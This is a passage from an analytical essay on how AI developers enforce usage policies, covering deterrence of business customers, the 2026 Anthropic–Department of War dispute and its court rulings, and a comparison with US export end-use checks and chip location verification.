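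A warning does the customer little direct harm, but it can raise the customer's estimate of the chance of being cut off. Suppose a firm would lose $10 million if the developer terminated its access, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer will notice a breach and a 20% chance that it will then terminate. The expected loss is $600,000, so a breach that saves $2 million looks attractive. After a warning, the firm knows that the developer is watching and that it can no longer plead ignorance. If it now puts the chances at 80% and 50%, the expected loss is $4 million and it should stop.

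Threatening penalties only works if the developer follows through. A firm that has received four warnings and no penalty will reasonably conclude that the chance of a penalty is close to zero. A throttle that costs $300,000 can become an ordinary business expense for a firm that saves $2 million by ignoring the rule. A warning also gives a dishonest customer time to move its data or open new accounts, so it is a poor response to someone designing a weapon or running a fraud. In those cases, the developer should close the account at once and accept the consequences.

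Smaller penalties are also almost always private. A warned customer may change its behaviour, but its competitors don't hear about the warning, so they have no reason to revise their own estimates of p and q. Developers could partly fix this without naming anyone by publishing how many business customers they warned, throttled and terminated each year, and which rules those customers had broken.

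## Government and military customers

A government that dislikes a developer's terms can negotiate or buy elsewhere, as a company can, but it can also penalise the developer for insisting on them. The US Department of War (formerly called the Department of Defense) did this to Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic challenged the penalties in two courts. The evidence in those cases is the best public account of how a usage policy works on a military network, and it shows that Anthropic had almost no way to enforce its policy there.

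### Claude on military networks

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national-security customers.

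Anthropic's published policy lets it tailor limits for governments, and it loosened them a great deal for the Department. By January 2026, the version that the Department's platform partners had accepted allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. As it always had, it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself picks a target, decides that it meets the criteria for attack and launches the weapon.

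For a long time the Department didn't treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

An "any lawful use" clause lets the customer use the model for anything the law allows, instead of holding it to the developer's list of forbidden uses. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment of Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform, the Department told Anthropic to accept such a clause and drop all its limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

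Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which is a judgment about the product. His argument about surveillance concerned the law, which he said was not written with AI in mind.

If an agency lawfully bought location records for 50 million phones, analysts spending ten minutes on each phone would need about 8.3 million hours to read them, or a year's work for more than 4,000 people. Until recently, the cost of that labor protected people even where the law didn't. A model could now write a file on every owner, and an "any lawful use" clause would let the agency use it that way until Congress or a court objected.

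Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, later declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If so, the Department had a fair complaint, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to answer a call. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the two bans.

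Relations between Anthropic and the Department got worse after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the Maduro raid. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to the use.

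On 9 January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from and the second that it was too important to lose. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

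### The sanctions of February and March

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

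On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". The Department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Civilian agencies also followed the President's order, including two that had no dispute with Anthropic about weapons. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of that week.

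Anthropic sued on 9 March. It presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In this dispute the customer could inflict a larger loss on the developer than the developer could inflict on it, and other developers could see this happen.

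### What Anthropic could see and stop

Judge Lin called the usage policy for the Department's work "a purely contractual limit". She found, and the government didn't dispute, that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and couldn't directly see how the Department used the model.

Once Anthropic delivers a finished model, it can't access, alter or shut down the copy on the Department's systems. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the Department test before anyone uses it. Anthropic also can't read the Department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block an answer. The customer therefore holds whatever evidence of a breach exists.

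The government offered no evidence in court that Anthropic could access the military's Claude system, and it backed away from the claim. It had a strong reason to prove the claim, because Michael's memorandum justifying the designation relied on the idea that Anthropic might have a backdoor or disable Claude during a war. Some commentary on the dispute describes Anthropic's engineers as able to monitor the military's queries, but the court record is much better evidence. The commentators may have been thinking of ordinary commercial Claude, where Anthropic does run live safeguards and can review flagged material.

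The finding rests on declarations from Anthropic that the government didn't rebut, and no independent engineer inspected the system for the court. It also covers only *direct* visibility, so Anthropic could still hear things from users, contractors and its own cleared staff.

The only known case of this is the question an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the overseas operation. Anthropic's commercial terms oblige ordinary customers to answer reasonable questions about their use, but Michael cited this one as a reason to designate the company a risk. That will make executives more hesitant to ask again. Anthropic also seems to know little about what Claude did later. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

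The two bans therefore passed only the first of the four steps between a rule and its effect. They bound the Department's partners, but Anthropic would almost certainly not have noticed a breach.

The most likely reason the Department fought so hard to remove a limit that nobody could enforce is that it expected people to obey it. Government lawyers read contracts, and a contractor such as Palantir has its own reasons not to break a supplier's terms. An official who knew of a breach might leak it. Hegseth also objected on principle to suppliers having any "veto power" and may have wanted to set an example for the rest. Outsiders cannot measure any of this, but it suggests that a purely contractual limit can influence a law-abiding customer, at least until the customer has it removed.

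### Two laws, two rulings

Each of the laws that Hegseth used sends challenges to a different court, which is why Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a national security system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage an IT product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
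| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Department, by 2 to 1 |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stays in force |

Judge Lin, in San Francisco, concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Once the backdoor theory was gone, the Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had aired the dispute in the press. Lin thought the government's conduct didn't fit a real fear of sabotage, because it had threatened to force Anthropic to supply it, kept negotiating, and later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work.

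Judge Lin also found that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk and should have had a chance to respond before losing its business. The record didn't show that the Department had considered milder measures, which the law requires. Hegseth's order to contractors to drop Anthropic altogether went beyond what the statute authorises. Anthropic lost on its claim that the President had exceeded his powers, and Judge Lin stressed that the Department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

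The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, relied on the ordinary dictionary meanings of "manipulate" (to control a product skilfully) and "deny" (to decline to allow a function). Neither requires a bad motive, and Katsas wrote that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

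On this reading, Anthropic's safety training was enough. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the opinion noted that these restrictions had more than once blocked government users' requests. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the Department will always need newer versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one.

The two courts' accounts of the facts are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Judge Lin was describing a copy of the model already on the Department's machines, which Anthropic can't access or change, while Katsas was describing the next version, which Anthropic will train. But Katsas also treated two kinds of limit as one. The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms, while the refusals came from training. The one incident Judge Lin examined involved the Centers for Disease Control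 and Prevention, which was using commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. An extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) sets out the timeline. Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, and the Department had kept buying from it. Talks continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Michael's memorandum partly supports both courts, because he listed Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile" use of the press among the factors that had raised the risk.

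The majority thought any error over the missing notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since put its case to Hegseth and lost. It also accepted that he could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

Judge Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage", and covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She didn't decide the free-speech claim, because she thought the statute didn't authorise the designation.

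Her reading seems better than the majority's, which has an odd consequence for OpenAI. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests, and it says its tools refuse defence uses that cross its red lines. By the majority's definitions, it is controlling how a product works so as to decline some functions, and it is protected because the Department hasn't objected. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower kind of threat.

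Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Lin blocked the President's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. The Department and its contractors must keep Claude out of work for the Department.

Both cases could run for years. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November. Anthropic says the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings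 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had already appealed an earlier temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI reportedly finished its deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Google and xAI soon reached their own. A lawsuit described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* led to the release of more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted.

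OpenAI described the deal in a post titled *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Anthropic had relied on a written ban, while OpenAI relied mostly on keeping control over how its models are deployed. It runs the models in the cloud instead of handing over a copy, keeps its own safeguards in place and has engineers with security clearances involved. The written limits are tied to existing law. OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

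OpenAI should therefore have a better chance than Anthropic did of noticing a breach, and perhaps of blocking it. But a limit tied to existing law adds little to an "any lawful use" clause. In the example of the 50 million phones, the agency bought the records lawfully, so it could argue that analysing them isn't surveillance in the legal sense, and OpenAI's engineers might then have no breach to report even if they saw the analysis happening.

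The papers confirm only part of OpenAI's account. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't tell whether it provides for OpenAI to oversee the military or the military to oversee OpenAI. In two other documents, the Department asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals. Both sides said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term.

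Embedded engineers could be the most useful part of the arrangement, but only if what they learn reaches the people who enforce the policy. That apparently didn't happen at Microsoft. An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance may be legally barred from describing a classified project to colleagues without one, and her job is to help the customer succeed.

Google's and xAI's papers contain no oversight section, but this is weak evidence about their terms because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts and had received only OpenAI's. In 2025, Google withdrew its years-old promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. OpenAI had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024.

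The original July 2025 agreements gave all four developers more contact with the military than an ordinary supplier would have. The Department could brief them on missions and threats, and they agreed to forecast the risks of their own models and take part in tabletop exercises. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. Developers would have learned from the briefings and exercises roughly what the military wanted the models for, but a general briefing wouldn't show whether a particular unit was breaking a particular limit.

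### Remedies that come too late

A developer that caught the government breaking a limit would still struggle to do anything about it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government contracts law at George Washington University, argues that a supplier's remedies come after the fact and that the supplier may not be able to terminate the contract.

Suppose an agency signs an ordinary federal contract that bans mass surveillance, and a leak reveals a year later that it has ignored the ban. By then the surveillance has already happened. The developer must first file a claim with the contracting officer, a government employee, and can then go to a board of appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. These bodies mostly award money, and the breach has cost the developer very little.

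Stopping work is also risky for the developer. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires suppliers to keep working while a dispute is unresolved. If the developer stops and can't prove the breach, perhaps because the evidence is classified, it is in default and may owe the government the extra cost of a replacement. The government, however, can normally end a contract whenever it wants. Prototype agreements like those of July 2025 can depart from the standard rules, so a developer with enough bargaining power might negotiate a right to withdraw.

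If Tillipman is right, a supplier that wants its limits followed needs a way to prevent breaches, such as training the model to refuse or controlling the machines it runs on. Those measures would also worry a commander most, and the D.C. Circuit has now treated trained refusals as a lawful reason to exclude a supplier.

### The case for the government

The Department's position is stronger than its social media posts made it look. Elected officials decide how the country fights and answer to voters for it, while Amodei answers to his board and investors. Congress can change the law on surveillance if it thinks the law is out of date. Amodei himself accepted that the Department, not a private company, makes military decisions.

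The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company can criticise the government or turn down its business, but can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The principle would also apply to a company with politics opposite to Anthropic's. A supplier allowed to refuse help with domestic surveillance could later refuse to support an unpopular alliance.

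The Department uses Claude inside other companies' products, so one developer's policy can affect many systems whose operators never dealt with that developer. An officer who finds in the middle of an operation that the model won't do a task can't switch suppliers right away. The majority in Washington gave this concern a lot of weight, and it applies even if Anthropic behaves well.

Anthropic's best answer is that the government can simply not buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this argument to the appeals court. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Department off Claude. Declining to buy would have protected the Department from an unreliable supplier nearly as well as the designation did. It might have missed Claude inside contractors' products,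 but a contract clause requiring contractors to leave Claude out of military work could have dealt with that. It's hard to see what military purpose Hegseth's ban on unrelated business served.

The accountability argument is also weaker for secret programmes. Voters can't judge surveillance they don't know about, and the public saw the contracts only because journalists sued for them. Allowing "any lawful use" does nothing to make up for this lack of public scrutiny, though the lack doesn't make Anthropic the right body to decide.

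### How much the military needed Claude

The Department's behaviour suggests that replacing Claude was hard. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". His order to cut off the company required it to keep supplying the Department for up to six months. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command had used Claude for the bombing of Iran despite the ban, including to identify targets.

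In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want to manage how the Department obtained AI during an active conflict. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos around the same time.

In the deterrence model, a customer that depends this heavily on its supplier has a lot to lose. But Anthropic couldn't credibly threaten sudden termination, because it couldn't switch off the deployed copies and cutting off support in wartime might have led to deaths. It could withhold the next model, which would hurt over a year or two, since an army running last year's AI falls behind one with a newer model. That sanction is far too slow to stop a particular operation, and the Department responded to it by signing with three competitors, much as Israel reportedly picked the Nimbus suppliers that accepted its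 conditions.

Some people inside those competitors disliked this. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

### Civilian agencies

The same clause may also appear in civilian contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a clause that would let those agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose.

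Civilian agencies mostly use models for work unrelated to weapons, so the proposed clause would mainly affect ordinary usage rules. Suppose a benefits office uses Claude to recommend which claims to reject. Under the clause, the office would have to follow Anthropic's rules on human review and disclosure only where the law required the same thing. Some laws give claimants a right to a hearing or an explanation, but they don't generally require anyone to disclose the use of AI.

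Developers could refuse to sell on those terms, as Anthropic refused the Department. They would give up a large market, and after the events of 2026 they would also have to consider what else the government might do to them.

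## Comparison with end-use checks in export control

Governments tried to control what foreign buyers do with dangerous products long before AI developers faced a similar problem. A US company that sells a precision machine tool to a foreign factory can't see the tool once it arrives. The factory could use it to make missile parts, or sell it to somebody who will. The US government relies on licences, signed statements of use and end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm that the declared user has the exported item and is using it for the declared purpose. These rules are legally binding, so they give some idea of what legal power would add to a usage policy.

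### How a check works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military applications. For example, a US company might want to sell a controlled machine tool to a factory in Turkey.

The company first applies for a licence. According to the National Law Review, a typical application describes the item, names the companies that will receive it and their owners, and explains how the companies will use it. For some sales, Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules also require an end-user certificate or a statement signed by the buyer. BIS can attach conditions to the licence, such as a ban on reselling the item.

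Before deciding on a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can carry out a pre-licence check, in which an officer visits to see whether the factory exists and plausibly needs the tool. If BIS grants the licence, it can carry out a post-shipment verification, in which an officer visits after delivery to confirm that the tool is there and being used as promised. BIS (2020) wrote both kinds of check into its regulations.

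The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, in *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), set out how BIS chooses whom to visit. Specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions, including exports that didn't need a licence. They notify the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges the visit through the US embassy, so the factory often knows that somebody is coming. The officer then recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision:

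- Favourable, if the user is complying with the licence and the regulations.
- Unfavourable, if there are signs of a breach, such as a missing item or a forbidden use.
- Unverified, if the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or had no office at its address.

BIS can restrict a buyer just because it couldn't confirm the buyer's account. Developers have no equivalent of this "unverified" rating, so if a recruitment firm gives Anthropic vague answers about its human reviews, Anthropic must decide whether that amounts to a breach.

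### What follows a failed or refused check

After an unfavourable check, BIS staff must open an investigative lead and put the parties on an internal watch list, which brings extra scrutiny to later licence applications. After an unverified check, they add the parties to the watch list and can nominate them to the public Unverified List.

A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, but FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List* explains that exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply it. Even for goods that need no licence, the exporter must first get a signed statement in which the buyer declares the end use and agrees to cooperate with future checks.

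The Entity List is harsher. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it for parties that it reasonably believes are involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Exporters need a licence to supply them, which BIS can refuse. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* points out that a failed check also hurts the American exporter, which may lose the sale. Exporters therefore have a reason to choose customers that will allow checks.

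In October 2022 BIS set deadlines for these steps. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a company that doesn't complete a check within 60 days of the request goes on the Unverified List. If the check still isn't complete after another 60 days because the host government hasn't cooperated, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. For example, if BIS asked to visit a Chinese factory on 1 March and Beijing wouldn't allow it, the factory would go on the Unverified List after 30 April, and BIS would start the Entity List process after 29 June.

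JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* reported that BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, and removed nine on the day it announced the policy. Under this policy, a company can be punished for a decision its government made. That is harsh, but otherwise a government could protect its companies from inspection by not answering requests for checks.

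BIS seldom followed through, at least in the cases the Office of Inspector General examined. The office reviewed 94 unverified checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. None of the 29 from 2022 led to a listing on the Unverified List, and only 8 of the 65 from 2023 did, although the new policy was in force for nearly all of that year. Specialists conceded that they should have nominated the parties in 19 other cases. In one of these, a supposed Hong Kong buyer had no premises there and didn't answer the request for a visit. The officer recommended listing the company, but BIS did not list it.

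The Entity List has exceptions too. In its *Annual Report to Congress*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that it granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies under the Biden administration, mostly for the chipmaker SMIC and the electronics company Huawei, and only 16 in the last nine months of 2025. BIS's current leadership has an obvious interest in that comparison, but a 2023 House committee report, cited in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025), contains a similar complaint about the earlier period.

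### How many exports BIS checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports just over 1,440 checks in 60 countries the year before. Only 54 of the 1,840 were pre-licence checks, and the rest took place after shipment.

In calendar 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications, presumably including those it refused, and made roughly one pre-licence check for every 565. Its 1,786 post-shipment checks would have covered about 6% of that total if each had concerned a different licence. The share of licensed shipments checked is smaller, because one licence can cover many shipments and some checks concerned goods that needed no licence. If the average licence covered ten shipments, for illustration, the share would be at most about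 0.6%. The Inspector General estimates that BIS checks less than 1% of all items exported each year.

The most detailed recent results cover the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). These rates don't apply to exports in general, because specialists had picked the shipments as risky. They might understate the problem among risky shipments, since most of the specialists the auditors interviewed gave no sign of using BIS's criteria for choosing targets.

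The auditors found other weaknesses that would be familiar to anyone who has tried to enforce a usage policy:

- Specialists sifted millions of shipping records by hand, with spreadsheets. A senior official compared it to finding a needle in a haystack.
- One specialist looked at shipments up to 12 months old, and another at shipments up to five years old.
- Of 157 checks that the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the main database. For seven of them, nobody could find any documents at all.
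- BIS had no real way to measure whether the checks improved compliance.

BIS also has few inspectors. In mid-2025 it had 12 export control officers abroad, in cities such as Beijing, Dubai and Istanbul. They or their colleagues in those posts made 88% of the year's checks, or about 135 per officer. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) mentions reports that two officers covered all of China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the bureau now had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He described its enforcement resources as "spread too thin". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had already found that BIS made few checks in countries known for passing American chips on to Russia.

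### Checks on weapons

Two other programmes cover American weapons. The State Department's Blue Lantern checks arms that US companies sell abroad directly, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry covers equipment that the US government supplies.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* summarises Blue Lantern's latest results. In fiscal year 2025 the State Department began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases and found 27% of them unfavourable, compared with 6% for BIS. The two rates aren't comparable because Blue Lantern counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, while BIS would call it unverified. Refusals accounted for 55 of the roughly 95 unfavourable cases. The State Department also picks its cases based on warning signs, such as an unfamiliar buyer.

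A few cases can change a region's rate sharply. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50% in a year, but only about 16 new checks, roughly 4% of the total, were in that region.

Golden Sentry is a large inspection programme, but the government doesn't learn from it how people use the equipment. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the programme checks whether recipients still have the equipment and store it securely. They had not designed it to verify use, according to GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022).

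The same audit examined 220 Jeeps that the United States gave Guatemala for counter-narcotics work. On 31 August 2018, Guatemala's president announced that he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission that was reportedly investigating him. That day, seven of the Jeeps, with weapons mounted, circled the US embassy and then parked outside the commission's headquarters. GAO's *End-Use Monitoring in the Northern Triangle* says the Jeeps fell outside Golden Sentry because the Defense Department had supplied them under a different law. Neither department opened a formal investigation. The Defense Department had no authority to take the Jeeps back, so it held back 38 more and stopped supplying the units responsible.

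Anthropic was in much the same position with Claude Gov, since it couldn't reach the copies already on military networks and could only withhold the next version. (The department that demanded "any lawful use" from Anthropic also gives equipment to foreign governments that must agree to use it only for authorised purposes.)

GAO has kept finding problems since then. According to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have broken US agreements. The State Department, which must investigate them, had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and couldn't show that it had assessed most of the others. GAO blames unclear guidance and poor records. Reluctance to embarrass allies could also play a part, though GAO's findings don't establish that. An AI developer could similarly hold back for fear of losing a big customer.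 In 2026 the Defense Department updated its policies on investigating misuse, but GAO's recommendation to evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how arms are used remained open.

### Advanced AI chips

AI chips are hard to control because they are small, expensive and easy to resell. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The servers came from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. One of the accused, Wally Liaw, was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro.

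A court filing on 9 October showed that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, had pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. In a separate case, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

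An end-use check confirms only where a server was on the day of the visit. A front company could pass a check in Malaysia on Monday and ship the servers on Friday. The number of servers is a smaller obstacle. At an assumed $300,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy more than 8,000 servers, but officers can count hundreds in one visit to a data centre.

Location verification would replace occasional visits with frequent automatic tests. In one design, a trusted computer sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key that its owner can't copy. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. If the answer arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip moved from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer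 a computer in Singapore.

A congested network can delay a chip's response even if no one has moved the chip. A fast response doesn't prove that the declared company is using the chip, since a customer in China could rent it over the internet while it stays in Singapore. Foreign buyers may also dislike a chip that reports its location to the United States.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control bills in April 2026, including bills on advanced chips. Chipmakers have no duty under a bill until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

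### Export controls and usage policies compared

The table compares the two systems. A hosted model is one that runs on the developer's or a cloud platform's machines.

| | US export controls | Usage policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Statute and regulations, which also cover resale abroad | Contract, which mostly binds the company that signed it |
| Who inspects | Government officers, in person | The developer or cloud platform, mostly with software |
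| Host government's consent | Usually needed in practice | Not needed, unless a government is the customer |
| What they check | Who has the item, where it is, and visible signs of use | Prompts and outputs, where the developer or platform can see them |
| Penalties | Fines, prison and restricted access to US goods | Warnings, limits, suspension and lost indemnities |
| Withdrawing access | Officials can block the next shipment but rarely recover the last | The developer can switch off a hosted model, but not a copy on the customer's machines |

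Export law applies even to people who have no contract with the exporter. If a Turkish factory illegally resells an American machine tool to a Russian company, the US government can charge the factory, the Russian company and any middleman who knew about the violation. Anthropic enforces its usage policy through contracts, so it can't sue a recruitment agency for misusing a hiring tool bought from one of Anthropic's customers.

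Penalties are the other big difference. BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025, with prison sentences totaling 2,668 months. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Kessler credits tougher enforcement and says that many businesses used to treat violations as a cost of doing business. That may be true, but these totals depend on a few large cases. One settlement with Cadence Design Systems, over chip-design tools sent to restricted Chinese parties, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. BIS also imposed a $300 million penalty in 2023, the year before the small 2024 total.

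Large penalties matter because visits are so rare. If a company expects to make $1 million by diverting a shipment and puts the chance of a visit at 1%, visits alone would deter it only if it feared a loss of more than $100 million. Fear of prison adds to the deterrent, because a company can't pass a prison sentence on to its customers, and so does the risk that an informer or another agency will report the scheme. Developers can't imprison anyone, but they can monitor far more of the activity. Anthropic can run a classifier on every request to its own API, while BIS inspects fewer than one exported item in a hundred.

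Anthropic would need visits to check compliance with the rules it can't check from traffic, such as human review. These visits needn't cost much. By Sacra's count, more than 11,900 customers pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. At BIS's pace of 135 visits per officer, 88 inspectors could visit each of them once a year. If each inspector cost $300,000, including travel, the total would be about $26 million, less than a tenth of 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Even if sampling a firm's review logs took five times as long as finding a machine tool, the total would be under half of 1%. Cost therefore doesn't explain why developers don't inspect. The remaining explanations are that they lack audit rights and are reluctant to annoy paying customers.

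A developer can also act faster than BIS, because it can switch off a hosted model in minutes, while BIS can't switch off a machine tool in Turkey. But the developer is in a weaker position than BIS when a customer runs its own copy of the model, because the developer has no inspectors or prosecutors and the customer may never need anything more from it.

Outsiders know much more about the failures of export control than about failures in AI developers' enforcement. The Inspector General read BIS's case files and counted the companies that staff forgot to list, and Congress has required yearly reports on licensing since 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has published a comparable review of how the two companies handle suspicious business customers. BIS may look less competent than the developers partly because auditors have examined it.

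### Whether export law reaches AI models

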